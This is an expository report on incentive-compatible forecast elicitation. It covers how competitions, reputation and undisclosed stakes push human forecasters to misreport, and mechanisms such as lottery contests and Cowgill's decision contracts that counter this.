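Most forecasters probably care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who receives a proper score and also wants to outperform another forecaster. They find that she should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

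A simple case shows how much. The principal pays the quadratic fee and adds a bonus of B dollars for beating a rival. The forecaster has no idea what the rival will say, so she treats every report from 0 to 1 as equally likely, whatever the outcome. If she reports r, she beats him with probability r when the event happens and 1 − r when it does not. Her overall chance of the bonus is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is the improper linear score from the start of the report. Adding it to the quadratic fee gives a best report of

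r = p + B(2p − 1)/200

unless this lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

| Belief | Report with a $20 bonus | Report with a $100 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If her beliefs are well calibrated and she is competing for a $20 bonus, events that she forecasts at 0.86 will happen 80 per cent of the time. She will look overconfident although she isn't, as Lichtendahl and Winkler also point out. A principal who understands the contest can correct for this, here by adding 0.1 to her report and dividing the sum by 1.2. But the right correction depends on what she expects her rival to report. If she were sure that he would report 0.7, she would report just over 0.7 instead of 0.62.

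Some contestants study their rivals. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, holds an annual contest to forecast the games of an American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five place. This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate misreporting, because the winner described the method himself. It also shows that contestants can spend effort predicting one another instead of the games.

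Exaggeration does not always harm a principal who combines many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others, who show that in one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration partly corrects this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can use honest reports.

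### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. Their contest therefore picks the winner by lottery, and forecasters with better scores have a higher chance of winning.

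Setting each forecaster's odds of winning by dividing her score by the total of all the scores does not reward honest reports, because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and her one rival reports 0.5, which scores 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 whatever happens. If the event occurs, her score and the total are both high, so a given increase in her score adds less to her odds than it would if the event did not occur. Her best report is therefore about 0.70, which gives her a higher score than an honest report would if the event does not occur.

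Their mechanism, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism or ELF, borrows its solution from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. She can't influence the others' scores, so subtracting them leaves her best report unchanged. For one event and n forecasters, ELF works as follows:

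1. Score every report between 0 and 1 with a strictly proper rule, such as 1 − (r − x)².
2. Start each forecaster with a 1/n chance of the prize.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner with these chances, which always add up to one.

If the event happens, the forecasters who reported 0.6 and 0.7 score 0.84 and 0.91, and the first has a 46.5 per cent chance of the prize. If it does not, they score 0.64 and 0.51, and her chance is 56.5 per cent. If she believes the probability of the event is 0.6, her overall chance of winning is 50.5 per cent by her own estimate. Reporting 0.71 would lower this to 49.9 per cent. Because there is only one prize, her attitude to risk doesn't affect her report, though a stake in the event would distort it, as in other lottery schemes.

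Making honesty the best strategy also makes the contest worse at picking the better forecaster. With these numbers, if the true probability is 0.6, the better forecaster wins barely more often than the worse one. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, no mechanism that makes honesty strictly best can pick the better forecaster more often, under some technical conditions. With n contestants, the best forecaster's chance is lower still, because nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. Among a hundred contestants, a forecaster who is always certain and always right wins at most one time in fifty. The incentive to be honest shrinks too. A $1,000 prize awarded by lottery among a hundred contestants gives each of them the same incentive as a quadratic fee with a maximum of $10, under which a five-point lie costs two and a half cents.

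For contests with many questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances across the questions, but the 2/n limit still applies. Another mechanism, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still strictly the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that what they learn about one question tells them nothing about the others. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1.

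I-ELF can need a very large number of questions to identify the best forecaster reliably. Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.6, one forecaster always reports 0.6 and the other always reports 0.7. If both would report the same numbers in an ordinary contest, the higher total score identifies the better forecaster nine times in ten after about 160 questions. I-ELF needs about 16,000 to do as well, because the difference in skill is small and each lottery adds a lot of randomness. If the worse forecaster always reports 0.9, the ordinary contest needs about 20 questions and I-ELF about 200. An organiser who mainly wants to find the best forecaster may reasonably prefer the ordinary contest, provided the contestants don't distort their reports much.

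### Whether more questions make contestants honest

Even in a long contest, trying to score as well as possible is not always the best strategy, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Many organisers assume that it is, because luck should even out over enough questions, and so they rely on long contests to keep distortion small. The paper calls this assumption folklore.

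In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and her rivals know nothing, so they report 0.5 on every question. If there are 100 questions, each with one outcome she knows to be 60 per cent likely, and she reports 0.6 for those outcomes, she needs at least 56 of them to occur to win outright. The chance of that is about 82 per cent. If she reports 0.55 instead, she needs only 53, and her chance of winning rises to about 94 per cent. The lower report reduces her expected score, but it also makes the result less variable, which helps her more because she already has an advantage over her rivals. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that runs down the clock to protect its lead. A weak forecaster can improve her chances by exaggerating, just as a team that is behind takes risks.

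They prove that a well-informed forecaster can have an incentive to hedge no matter how many questions there are. Suppose her probabilities are all 0.1 or 0.9, there are at least 32 questions, and her rivals report close to their beliefs. She then has a better chance of winning if she reports 0.3 and 0.7 instead than if she makes any set of reports close to her beliefs. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone reports nearly honestly.

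With 32 such questions, honest reports would already win more than 99.9 per cent of the time against rivals who report 0.5, so she has hardly anything to gain by hedging. Her hedging can still do the principal a lot of harm, because a report of 0.7 when she believes 0.9 may lead him to a different decision. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that long contests still tend to pick the best forecaster even when the forecasts are far from honest.

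They also give conditions under which two forecasters will be approximately honest. Each must be quite uncertain about the other's reports, the difference between their scores must vary enough, and neither can expect to be far ahead or far behind. An extra point of score then adds about the same amount to a forecaster's chance of winning wherever it comes from. Maximising that chance is therefore nearly the same as maximising the expected score, which a forecaster does under a proper rule by reporting honestly. Their upper limit on how much any single report is distorted is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many questions.

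More questions tighten the limit, but they also reveal who is better, and the limit no longer applies once one forecaster expects to win. Contests with more than two forecasters are harder to analyse. Monroe and colleagues expect that each of several strong forecasters would have to beat the best score among the others, which would again encourage them to exaggerate. They advise, among other things, showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that fewer people know they are far ahead or far behind.

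### How forecasting platforms kept score in 2021

Public forecasting platforms combined prizes, rankings and scores in ways that gave users several reasons to submit forecasts that differed from what they believed. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell as they then operated.

The first simulation was of a Metaculus tournament with five questions about continuous quantities, prizes for the top three, and a perfect forecaster against 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2 per cent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 per cent. Once the tournament had about ten questions, distorting one helped much less. Good Judgment Open offered a different kind of prize, the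 title of "superforecaster", which forecasters in its top 2 per cent could earn. For a contestant near the cutoff, the title works much like a threshold bonus.

Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was also improper for questions that could close early. It averaged a forecaster's daily errors over the life of the question. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life and the early forecast determines the entire score. If it doesn't, those weeks count for only 2/52 of the score, and the forecaster can report 0 for the rest of the year. Her best report at the start is

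0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74

although her belief is 0.1. A forecaster could therefore earn a better expected score by announcing that an unlikely event was likely. The proper rule underneath had become improper through what looked like an administrative detail.

Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern of this kind on a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand by April 2021. The crowd's forecast was too high at first, as the rule would encourage. They did not think forecasters had done this consciously. People may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts tend to score well. A comment by a top forecaster on CSET-Foretell is better evidence of intent. He wrote that he would get many points if a question about antitrust lawsuits resolved positively, and that it could resolve negatively only years later, when he would probably no longer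 care about his score.

The platforms could also reward people for avoiding uncertain questions or keeping their reasoning to themselves, even if every forecast was honest. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster who has averaged 0.09 so far and wants a low average should skip any question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly. Someone competing for a share of a prize can also expect to win less if she explains her reasoning to her rivals. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time for this reason, especially in tournaments with money at stake.

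A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the platform for Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, defended part of the design in reply to an earlier version of the critique. The platform usually scored people relative to the crowd, so leaving a question blank scored the same as agreeing with the crowd, and forecasters had a reason to choose questions where the crowd was wrong. Sempere answered that small errors can matter too. If the crowd gives the Three Gorges Dam a 3 per cent chance of collapsing and the true chance is close to zero, correcting the error improves a forecaster's score by only 0.0018. The developer agreed that prizes for the top few places were a worry, and reported that awarding prizes by lottery had seemed "somewhat helpful".

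### Forecasting for a reputation

Professional forecasters compete for clients and jobs even when nobody offers a prize. Alan Greenspan, for example, ran an economic consulting firm for most of his career before joining the Federal Reserve Board. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows why a forecaster who wants to be known as accurate has reason not to report her best estimate when clients are trying to judge how good her private information is.

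Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent. An economist's own research points to 4 per cent, and she considers it exactly as reliable as the common view, so her best estimate is 3. If her clients assume she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 3 that her research pointed to 4. Once the growth figure is published, they will judge her by how close it came to 4. She expects growth of 3, so she would look better informed if they believed her research had pointed to 3. To give that impression, she has to forecast 2.5.

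Her clients may come to expect this. If they know that research pointing to 4 leads to a forecast of 2.5, she will have to forecast 2.25 to make them think that hers pointed to 3. Each time they adjust, she moves closer to the common view, and no precise forecast remains believable. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that clients can learn something from her in equilibrium, but less than she knows. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), they find that she can credibly convey at best the direction of her information, not its strength. She can tell her clients that growth will be higher than people expect, but they can't rely on her to say how much higher. The forecasts in this equilibrium are vague rather than biased towards the common view, partly because principals value a reputation for accuracy.

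The opposite incentive appears when a forecaster gains most from being right while others are wrong. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a contest with very many entrants, those whose forecasts are exactly right share the prize. Moving a little further from the common view slightly lowers a forecaster's chance of being right, but it lowers the number of people she would have to share with by more. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) gives a formula for the result. In the growth example, every contestant puts a weight of about 0.62 on her own research instead of one half, so the economist forecasts 3.24 per cent instead of 3.

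A contest can spread forecasts out even when nobody has private information, a result that Marinovic and colleagues credit to Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999). Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that a recession has a 60 per cent chance, each must predict "recession" or "no recession", and those who are right share $1,000. If 60 predict a recession, each of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a sixtieth of the prize, which is worth $10 on average. The other 40 each have a 40 per cent chance of winning a fortieth, which is also worth $10. Nobody gains by switching, so 40 people keep predicting the outcome that all 100 consider less likely, and the split in their forecasts does not reflect any disagreement about the chance of a recession.

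Marinovic and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both her reputation and winning a contest. She shifts her forecast towards the common view if reputation matters more to her and away from it if the contest does, and she is honest only at one exact balance between the two. Someone who knew the balance could still work out her estimate from a biased forecast, unless she cared so much about reputation that no fully informative forecast was possible.

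### What forecasters' errors reveal

The two motives produce different patterns of error. If a forecast is honest, its error can't be predicted from the forecast itself. If forecasters exaggerate, high forecasts will tend to be too high and low ones too low. If they shift their forecasts towards the common view and their clients fail to notice, high forecasts will tend to be too low.

The evidence on whether securities analysts herd is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies from 2006, by Chen and Jiang and by Bernhardt and colleagues, in which analysts gave too much weight to their own information. By contrast, Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices moved more when an analyst's recommendation was further from the consensus, which is consistent with investors expecting analysts to stay close to it. Other studies found that less experienced analysts herd more, as they might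 if they still had to build their reputations.

Honest forecasts always vary less than the outcomes, because forecasters with imperfect information give some weight to what everyone knows. Forecasts that lie close together therefore do not prove herding. Exaggerated forecasts do not prove that anyone is trying to come first, since a sincere but overconfident economist produces the same pattern, and an underconfident one will seem to be herding.

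Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of professional forecasters with surveys that publish names. A sincere but overconfident forecaster should give the same number in both, while one who wants attention has less reason to exaggerate in the anonymous survey. But anonymity also gives forecasters less reason to answer carefully, which weakens the comparison.

### Careers that reward a particular answer

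In these models the forecaster does not care whether growth turns out high or low, but many employers do. Marinovic and colleagues note that an analyst may bring her firm more investment-banking business by issuing optimistic forecasts about companies likely to raise capital. Her stake then pushes every forecast in the same direction, as the promoter's reward does.

Hong and Kubik (2003) compared securities analysts' earnings forecasts with their later moves between brokerage houses. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those who had been more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own house had helped to sell.

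Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) studied pay directly, using a major investment bank's confidential records. Analysts earned more if they contributed to investment-banking business or won recognition in a ranking based on clients' opinions. They found no evidence that pay rose with the accuracy of earnings forecasts, although accuracy was related to which analysts left the bank. For an analyst in no danger of losing her job, accuracy may therefore have added almost nothing to her pay. If so, even a small stake could change the forecast she reported by a lot.

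Fabo and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among researchers studying quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Central-bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and the central-bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. They were estimating the effects of a past policy, not forecasting, but their employers had a similar interest in the answer.

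All three studies show what employers rewarded, or at least what went together with success, but none measures what an analyst or researcher privately believed. Optimistic analysts may have been sincere, perhaps because they chose to cover companies they admired or came to share the views of the managers they spoke to every week. Central-bank economists may know more about their own policies than academics do, use different methods, or have joined the bank because they already thought such policies worked. An employer might also promote people for some other quality that goes with optimism.

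Selection can bias a profession's forecasts even if every analyst reports honestly. Suppose a company's true chance of meeting its target is 0.6, and analysts' honest beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. If banks keep only the more optimistic half, the average forecast of those who remain is 0.65. The average would be the same if banks kept everyone and each analyst added five percentage points to an honest forecast. A large quadratic fee could correct that exaggeration, but it would not change the forecasts of analysts who already report what they believe. To lower their average, the principal would have to consult the analysts the banks let go as well.

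## Asking experts what they stand to gain

Every correction so far needs a number that the expert knows and the principal doesn't. The natural way to get it is to ask, but the expert's answer is a second report, and she can choose it as she chooses the first, by working out what each possible answer would earn her.

### Ways to give a false account

Suppose again that the hall's owner pays the forecaster $4 whenever the mayor hires the hall, which he does if she reports a chance of rain of 0.5 or more. The mayor pays her the quadratic fee minus whatever her account implies she will gain from the hall. She can omit the owner's payment, overstate or understate it, or give the right amount but misdescribe who pays it, when, or on what conditions.

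| False account | What she tells the mayor | What he deducts | Beliefs she then misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | She gets nothing | Nothing | 0.300 to 0.5 |
| Understatement | She gets $1 for the hall | $1 for the hall | 0.327 to 0.5 |
| Overstatement | She gets $6 for the hall | $6 for the hall | 0.5 to 0.641 |
| Wrong payer | The tourist office pays her $4 for either venue | Nothing | 0.300 to 0.5 |
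| Wrong timing | The owner paid her $4 last year and owes her nothing now | Nothing | 0.300 to 0.5 |
| Wrong conditions | The owner pays her $4 for the hall, but only if it rains | $4 for the hall if it rains | 0.337 to 0.5 |

In the last three rows she gives the correct sum, but this helps the mayor little or not at all. He needs to know what she would receive under each decision and each outcome, and he can't learn that from a form that covers only amounts. A badly worded form can even lead to the same error when she answers honestly. If the question is what she has received in the past year, and the owner pays after the ceremony, she can truthfully write "nothing".

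### How the contract sets the direction of the lie

No forecaster would overstate what she stands to gain under this contract. Each dollar she leaves out saves her a dollar if the mayor hires the hall and costs her nothing if he doesn't, so she declares zero. If he accepted negative figures, she would claim to dislike the hall and ask him to compensate her.

The expert has the same reason to declare zero if the mayor leaves her fee alone and uses her answer only to interpret the forecast. If she told him about a $4 kickback, he would raise his threshold to 0.7, which would make the hall harder to get. A rule that bars anyone with a declared stake from giving a forecast would also make her say she has none.

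The lie changes direction if the mayor pays her for losing the kickback, as in Boutilier's first compensation rule. If he relies on her own figure, each extra dollar she declares earns her another dollar when he chooses the park. Suppose she declares $9 and he believes her. The park now brings her $9 from the mayor and the hall brings her $4 from the owner, so she prefers the park by $5. She will report just below 0.5 whenever she puts the probability of rain between 0.5 and about 0.724, where the cost of the lie reaches $5. The mayor then holds his ceremony outdoors on days when she expects rain. If he had believed a figure of $29, she would have sent him to the park even when she was certain of rain.

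He could try to balance the two temptations by capping declarations at $8, deducting half the declared sum when he hires the hall, and paying her the other half when he doesn't. A forecaster who plans to recommend the hall would then declare nothing, and one who plans to recommend the park would declare $8 and collect $4.

| What the mayor does with her figure | What she declares | What choosing the hall really costs her | Beliefs she misreports |
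|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts it if he hires the hall | $0 | $0 | 0.300 to 0.5 |
| Pays it if he chooses the park, up to $9 | $9 | $9 | 0.5 to 0.724 |
| Deducts half or pays half, up to $8 | $0 for the hall, $8 for the park | $4 | None |

The third scheme gets an honest forecast only by luck. The real charge for the hall is $4 whatever she declares, and that happens to equal her kickback. In all three schemes the mayor has in effect set a fixed charge without knowing the kickback, and a fixed charge gets an honest forecast only if it equals the kickback.

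### Why a forecast alone cannot guide the decision

*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that no contract can fully succeed without asking the expert to declare what she stands to gain. Suppose the principal asks only for a probability, and the expert could have either of two stakes, whatever she believes. If the contract makes an honest report at least as good for her as any other under both stakes, the principal's decision cannot depend on her report, though he can still pay her for accuracy.

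The proof uses the same graph as the theorem about proper rules. The mayor announces a payment for each combination of report and weather. He also announces x(r), the probability that he will hire the hall after a report of r, which may be 0, 1 or anything between. A forecaster with kickback k and belief p who reports r expects

k·x(r) + p·(payment if it rains) + (1 − p)·(payment if it stays dry)

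For a fixed report, her expected gain is a straight line in her belief that it will rain. The slope is the payment if it rains minus the payment if it stays dry. The kickback raises the line without changing its slope, because the owner pays her the same amount whether or not it rains.

Suppose one forecaster has no kickback, another has a kickback of $4, and honesty is best for both at every belief. Each has a curve showing the most she can expect at each belief. At a belief of 0.6 both report 0.6, so both curves touch lines of the same slope there, and the same is true at every other belief. Two curves whose slopes always match stay the same distance apart. At belief p that distance is $4 × x(p), the second forecaster's expected kickback, so x(p) is the same at every belief. The curves may have corners, where they have no single slope, but they have no jumps and too few corners to change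 the result.

The theorem would still apply if the $4 were one cent, because it concerns exact honesty. But under the quadratic fee, a forecaster with a one-cent kickback exaggerates only beliefs within one percentage point of the threshold, which would matter little to the mayor. When the range of possible stakes is small, Boutilier's limits on lies are more useful than the theorem. Boutilier also suggests that choosing partly at random might restore honesty. Because x(r) can be any probability, the theorem shows that randomising cannot restore exact honesty if the principal is unsure of the stake.

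The condition that either stake can go with any belief also matters. Suppose the mayor knew that the owner offers his $4 only to forecasters who think rain is more likely than not. The mayor could then charge $4 for the hall, which would cancel the kickback for forecasters who were offered it and give the others no reason to lie.

Boutilier left open whether a principal could elicit the expert's stake and forecast together. He mentioned preliminary results with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, which suggested that this is not generally possible if the principal then makes the decision that is best for himself. Cowgill avoids this problem by letting the decision depend on the expert's stake as well as her belief.

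### A charge that replaces the declaration

In Cowgill's main example, a manufacturer must decide whether to expand its production capacity. Expansion earns the firm 1 unit (say, a million dollars) if demand is high and loses it 1 unit if demand is low. A division manager believes that demand will be high with probability p. She also wants the expansion whatever the demand, because it may bring her a bigger budget and more staff. This benefit is worth s units to her, where s is between 0 and 1. The firm does not know p or s.

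The firm asks for both and expands if they add up to at least 1. If it expands and demand is low, the manager pays it 1. In every other case nobody pays anything. Her expected charge from an expansion is 1 − p, so she expects to gain

s − (1 − p) = s + p − 1

which is positive or zero exactly when the firm's rule is to expand. Here are six managers she might be:

| Stake s | Belief p | Her expected charge | Her gain if the firm expands | Decision | Firm's expected profit from expanding, before the charge | After the charge |
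|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Expand | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | Don't expand | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Expand | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Don't expand | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Expand | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Don't expand | 0.6 | 0.8 |

None of the managers gains by lying. The manager with a stake of 0.2 and a belief of 0.6 could get the expansion by declaring a stake of 0.4, but she would then expect to pay 0.4 for something worth 0.2 to her. If the manager with a stake of 0.8 and a belief of 0.3 declared a stake of only 0.1, the firm wouldn't expand, and she would give up an expected gain of 0.1.

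The firm could therefore drop both questions and offer her the expansion on the condition that she pays 1 if demand is low. Her choice would replace the declaration. It would reflect everything she stands to gain from the expansion, including a payment from the builder that she would never have declared, so she would gain nothing by misreporting who pays her. The charge also equals the firm's loss. Even if the builder had secretly promised her 5 and she chose to expand when she was certain that demand would be low, the firm would break even, provided she could pay.

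The firm gets a decision from the manager but learns very little about her forecast. All declarations that lead to expansion have the same consequences for her, so the truth is one of many equally good answers. If every combination of stake and belief is equally likely, managers who choose expansion have an average belief of 2/3 and those who decline it have an average of 1/3, but a manager in either group might hold almost any belief.

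Cowgill also gives examples in which the firm expands with some probability between 0 and 1. In one, the manager picks that probability and pays more for a higher one. Her choice then reveals her stake plus half her belief, but still doesn't reveal either one separately.

A firm that wants the exact probability could ask the expert for it separately and break the ties with a small quadratic fee, as long as the firm did not use the probability for any decision the expert cares about.

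The firm also has a reason not to ask the manager what she stands to gain. If the manager with a stake of 0.2 and a belief of 0.6 declares both numbers honestly, the firm should not expand under the rule. But it would be tempted to, because it now knows that expansion would earn it 0.2 on average even without the charge. A manager who foresees this can get her expansion without paying the charge. A firm that sees only her refusal is not tempted, because it expects to lose 1/3 by expanding.

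### What a bend in the cutoff costs

The *cutoff* is the smallest stake at which the firm expands, given the manager's belief. Here it is 1 − p, a straight line that falls from 1 to 0. Cowgill works out what the firm would have to pay for other cutoffs. To keep managers from misstating their beliefs, the firm may have to let even a manager with the lowest possible stake make a profit. The *implementation rent* is the smallest average profit that prevents misstatement, on top of whatever managers with larger stakes keep anyway. It is zero if the cutoff is straight or bends downwards, and each upward bend adds to it.

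Suppose the firm would like to expand whenever its and the manager's combined expected gain, s + 2p − 1, is positive. The cutoff for this rule falls from 1 at a belief of 0 to 0 at a belief of 0.5, then stays at 0, so it bends upwards at 0.5.

On the sloping part, a belief ten points higher makes up for a stake 0.2 smaller, twice as much as before. The contract therefore has to reward belief twice as strongly. One such contract pays the manager 1 if the firm expands and demand is high, and charges her 1 if it expands and demand is low. A manager with no stake and a belief of 0.75 then expects to make 0.5 from an expansion. The firm can't recover this money by offering worse terms to managers who declare high beliefs, because she would then declare a belief just under 0.5 and a small stake, and collect the payments intended for a manager with that belief and stake.

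For a cutoff made of straight pieces, the cost of an upward bend at belief t is

increase in slope × (average excess of beliefs over t − excess of the average belief over t)

where a belief below t counts as an excess of zero. If all beliefs are equally likely, the average excess over 0.5 is 0.125 and the average belief has no excess, so the rent is 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. This uses up everything the firm would otherwise have made, as one might expect from a contract that passes its whole profit to the manager. No other contract leads to the same decisions at a lower cost.

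The straight cutoff earns the firm 1/3 on average, even though it rules out some expansions that would benefit both sides. Cowgill proves that no contract earns the firm more when all combinations of stake and belief are equally likely. Selling the expansion for a fixed price of 0.5, regardless of demand, would earn the firm 1/4. The manager chooses honestly whatever the distribution of stakes and beliefs, but the firm must know that distribution to tell which contract is most profitable.

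Upward bends can arise when optimistic managers also tend to have larger stakes. In Cowgill's example, beliefs lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The cutoff that would be best if the firm could see beliefs bends upwards, and with it the firm earns 0.300 before a rent of about 0.020. Straightening the cutoff removes the rent and costs the firm only about 0.0002, so its profit rises by about 7 per cent. The best contract that ignores beliefs does only 1.2 per cent worse than the straightened one, because expansion is profitable on average at every belief in that range and the manager's information rarely matters. In another example, the most profitable cutoff keeps its bend, because removing it would cost more than the rent.

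The mayor's original rule is the extreme case. He wants to hire the hall at any belief of 0.5 or more, whatever the kickback, so his cutoff drops vertically at 0.5. Cowgill shows that no contract can produce such a jump, which is the theorem about forecasts in another form. But the mayor can come close. Suppose the kickback lies between $0 and $8 and all beliefs about rain are equally likely. He lets the forecaster choose the venue. If she chooses the hall, he pays her $196 when it rains and she pays him $204 when it stays dry. A forecaster with no kickback will choose the hall if her belief is at least 0.51, and one with an $8 kickback will do so if hers is at least 0.49.

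This costs the town about $48 on average, which is reasonable if the wrong venue can cost it $500. It follows Boutilier's advice to concentrate the incentives near the threshold, almost to the extreme. With the quadratic fee and a $4 deduction, the mayor would need a maximum fee of $40,000 to keep every lie within one percentage point. Narrowing the band of doubtful beliefs from two points to one roughly doubles the $48, and the cost grows without limit as the band shrinks toward zero.

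### What these contracts take for granted

Cowgill assumes that everyone can observe the outcome whatever the decision. The factory contract and the mayor's contract require this only if the firm expands or the mayor doesn't choose the park, since otherwise no money changes hands. But the expert must not be able to manipulate the outcome. A manager who owes the firm a million dollars if demand is low has a strong reason to tamper with the sales figures or bring next year's orders forward.

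The expert must also get nothing if she refuses the contract. In the factory example, this means that the firm won't expand unless she accepts the charge. Otherwise she may refuse and hope the firm expands anyway. This problem motivates Boutilier's strong participation condition.

Both contracts make the expert's pay uncertain and are designed for a risk-neutral expert. If a manager values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.38 and her belief is 0.5, she will accept the expansion only if her stake is at least 0.62, whereas a risk-neutral manager needs 0.5. The firm will therefore expand less often than it planned and will overestimate her pessimism when she refuses. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), citing Kadane and Winkler, notes that one should in principle also elicit an expert's attitude to risk. The contract would then have to elicit three private numbers instead of the two it was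 designed for.

The manager's stake must also be the same whether demand is high or low. Suppose the expansion brings her a promotion worth 0.5, but only if demand is high. She then accepts the charge only if 0.5p is at least 1 − p, so her belief p must be at least 2/3. With a steady stake of 0.5, a belief of 0.5 would be enough. She therefore makes the same choice as a manager with a steady stake of 1/3.

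The theorem also allows an exception when an expert's stake depends on the outcome. If the proof compares an expert who has no stake with one whose stake varies with the outcome, it shows that the decision can change only at a belief where the second expert expects to gain nothing from the change. A manager whose only interest in the expansion is a share of its profit expects to gain nothing from it at a belief of 0.5, where the firm also breaks even. The firm can pay her the ordinary quadratic fee and set its threshold for expanding at 0.5, and she will be honest however large her share is. This is another reason to prefer experts whose interests match the principal's.

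A principal usually can't check how an expert's stake varies with the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that even paying in chances of a prize assumes that the stake does not vary. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proposes asking about something else, a *proxy* in which the expert has no stake once the outcome is known. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), a woman has an interest in her husband's health, but once his health is settled, she has no further interest in how good his doctor is.

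A person drawn at random can also serve as a proxy. Suppose a doctor with a stake in a drug is forecasting whether a randomly chosen patient will recover, and everyone knows that half of the patients are over sixty. The principal asks her how likely the patient is to be over sixty if the patient recovers, and how likely if not. She answers 0.4 and 0.7. The two have to average out to 0.5, so her chance of recovery must be 2/3:

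0.4 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.5

Her stake doesn't distort either answer, because within each outcome it is the same for patients of any age. But the method deals only with a stake in the outcome. If she wants the drug approved, and the principal will approve it when the calculation gives a high enough number, she can do the same calculation and choose two answers that produce such a number.

Cowgill puts no limit on what the expert can be made to pay, and notes that a limit could change both the rent and the best contract. If the manager could pay at most half a unit, the firm might halve the charge. Its average profit would then fall from 1/3 to 1/4, and a manager with a stake of more than 0.5 would choose to expand even if she were certain that demand would be low. The mayor's contract works only if the weather forecaster can pay $204 after a dry weekend. If she can pay no more than $20, he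 might pay her $12 when she chooses the hall and it rains. A forecaster with no kickback would then choose the hall only if she thought the chance of rain was at least 62.5 per cent, while one with an $8 kickback would choose it at 37.5 per cent or more.

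## Disclosed and concealed payments in practice

Most experts with outside interests are more likely to fill in a disclosure form than to sign a contract like the mayor's. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain observes that disclosure is often the first or only remedy people try. The listener must then decide how much to discount what the expert says.

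Without a disclosure, he can only discount everybody a little. Suppose a quarter of experts inflate their forecasts by 0.10, as the promoter's $20 would lead them to do, the rest are honest, and nearby beliefs are equally common. Three in four reports of 0.70 then come from experts who believe 0.70, and one in four from experts who believe 0.60. The average belief behind the report is

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.675

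A listener who uses 0.675 is right on average, but his estimate is 2.5 percentage points too low for the honest experts and 7.5 points too high for the others. If he knew which experts had the stake, he could work out from each report exactly what probability the expert believes.

This calculation assumes that the experts receive a fee for accuracy, and that fee limits the exaggeration to ten points. Few advisers outside laboratories receive such a fee, so they lose nothing by exaggerating unless someone checks the advice or holds it against them later.

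### When listeners do not know an adviser's motives

Economists call advice *cheap talk* if the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) model analysts whose incentives investors do not know. Any uncertainty about those incentives prevents an honest analyst from passing on everything she knows. She can never credibly give investors good news, though she can credibly give them bad news under certain conditions.

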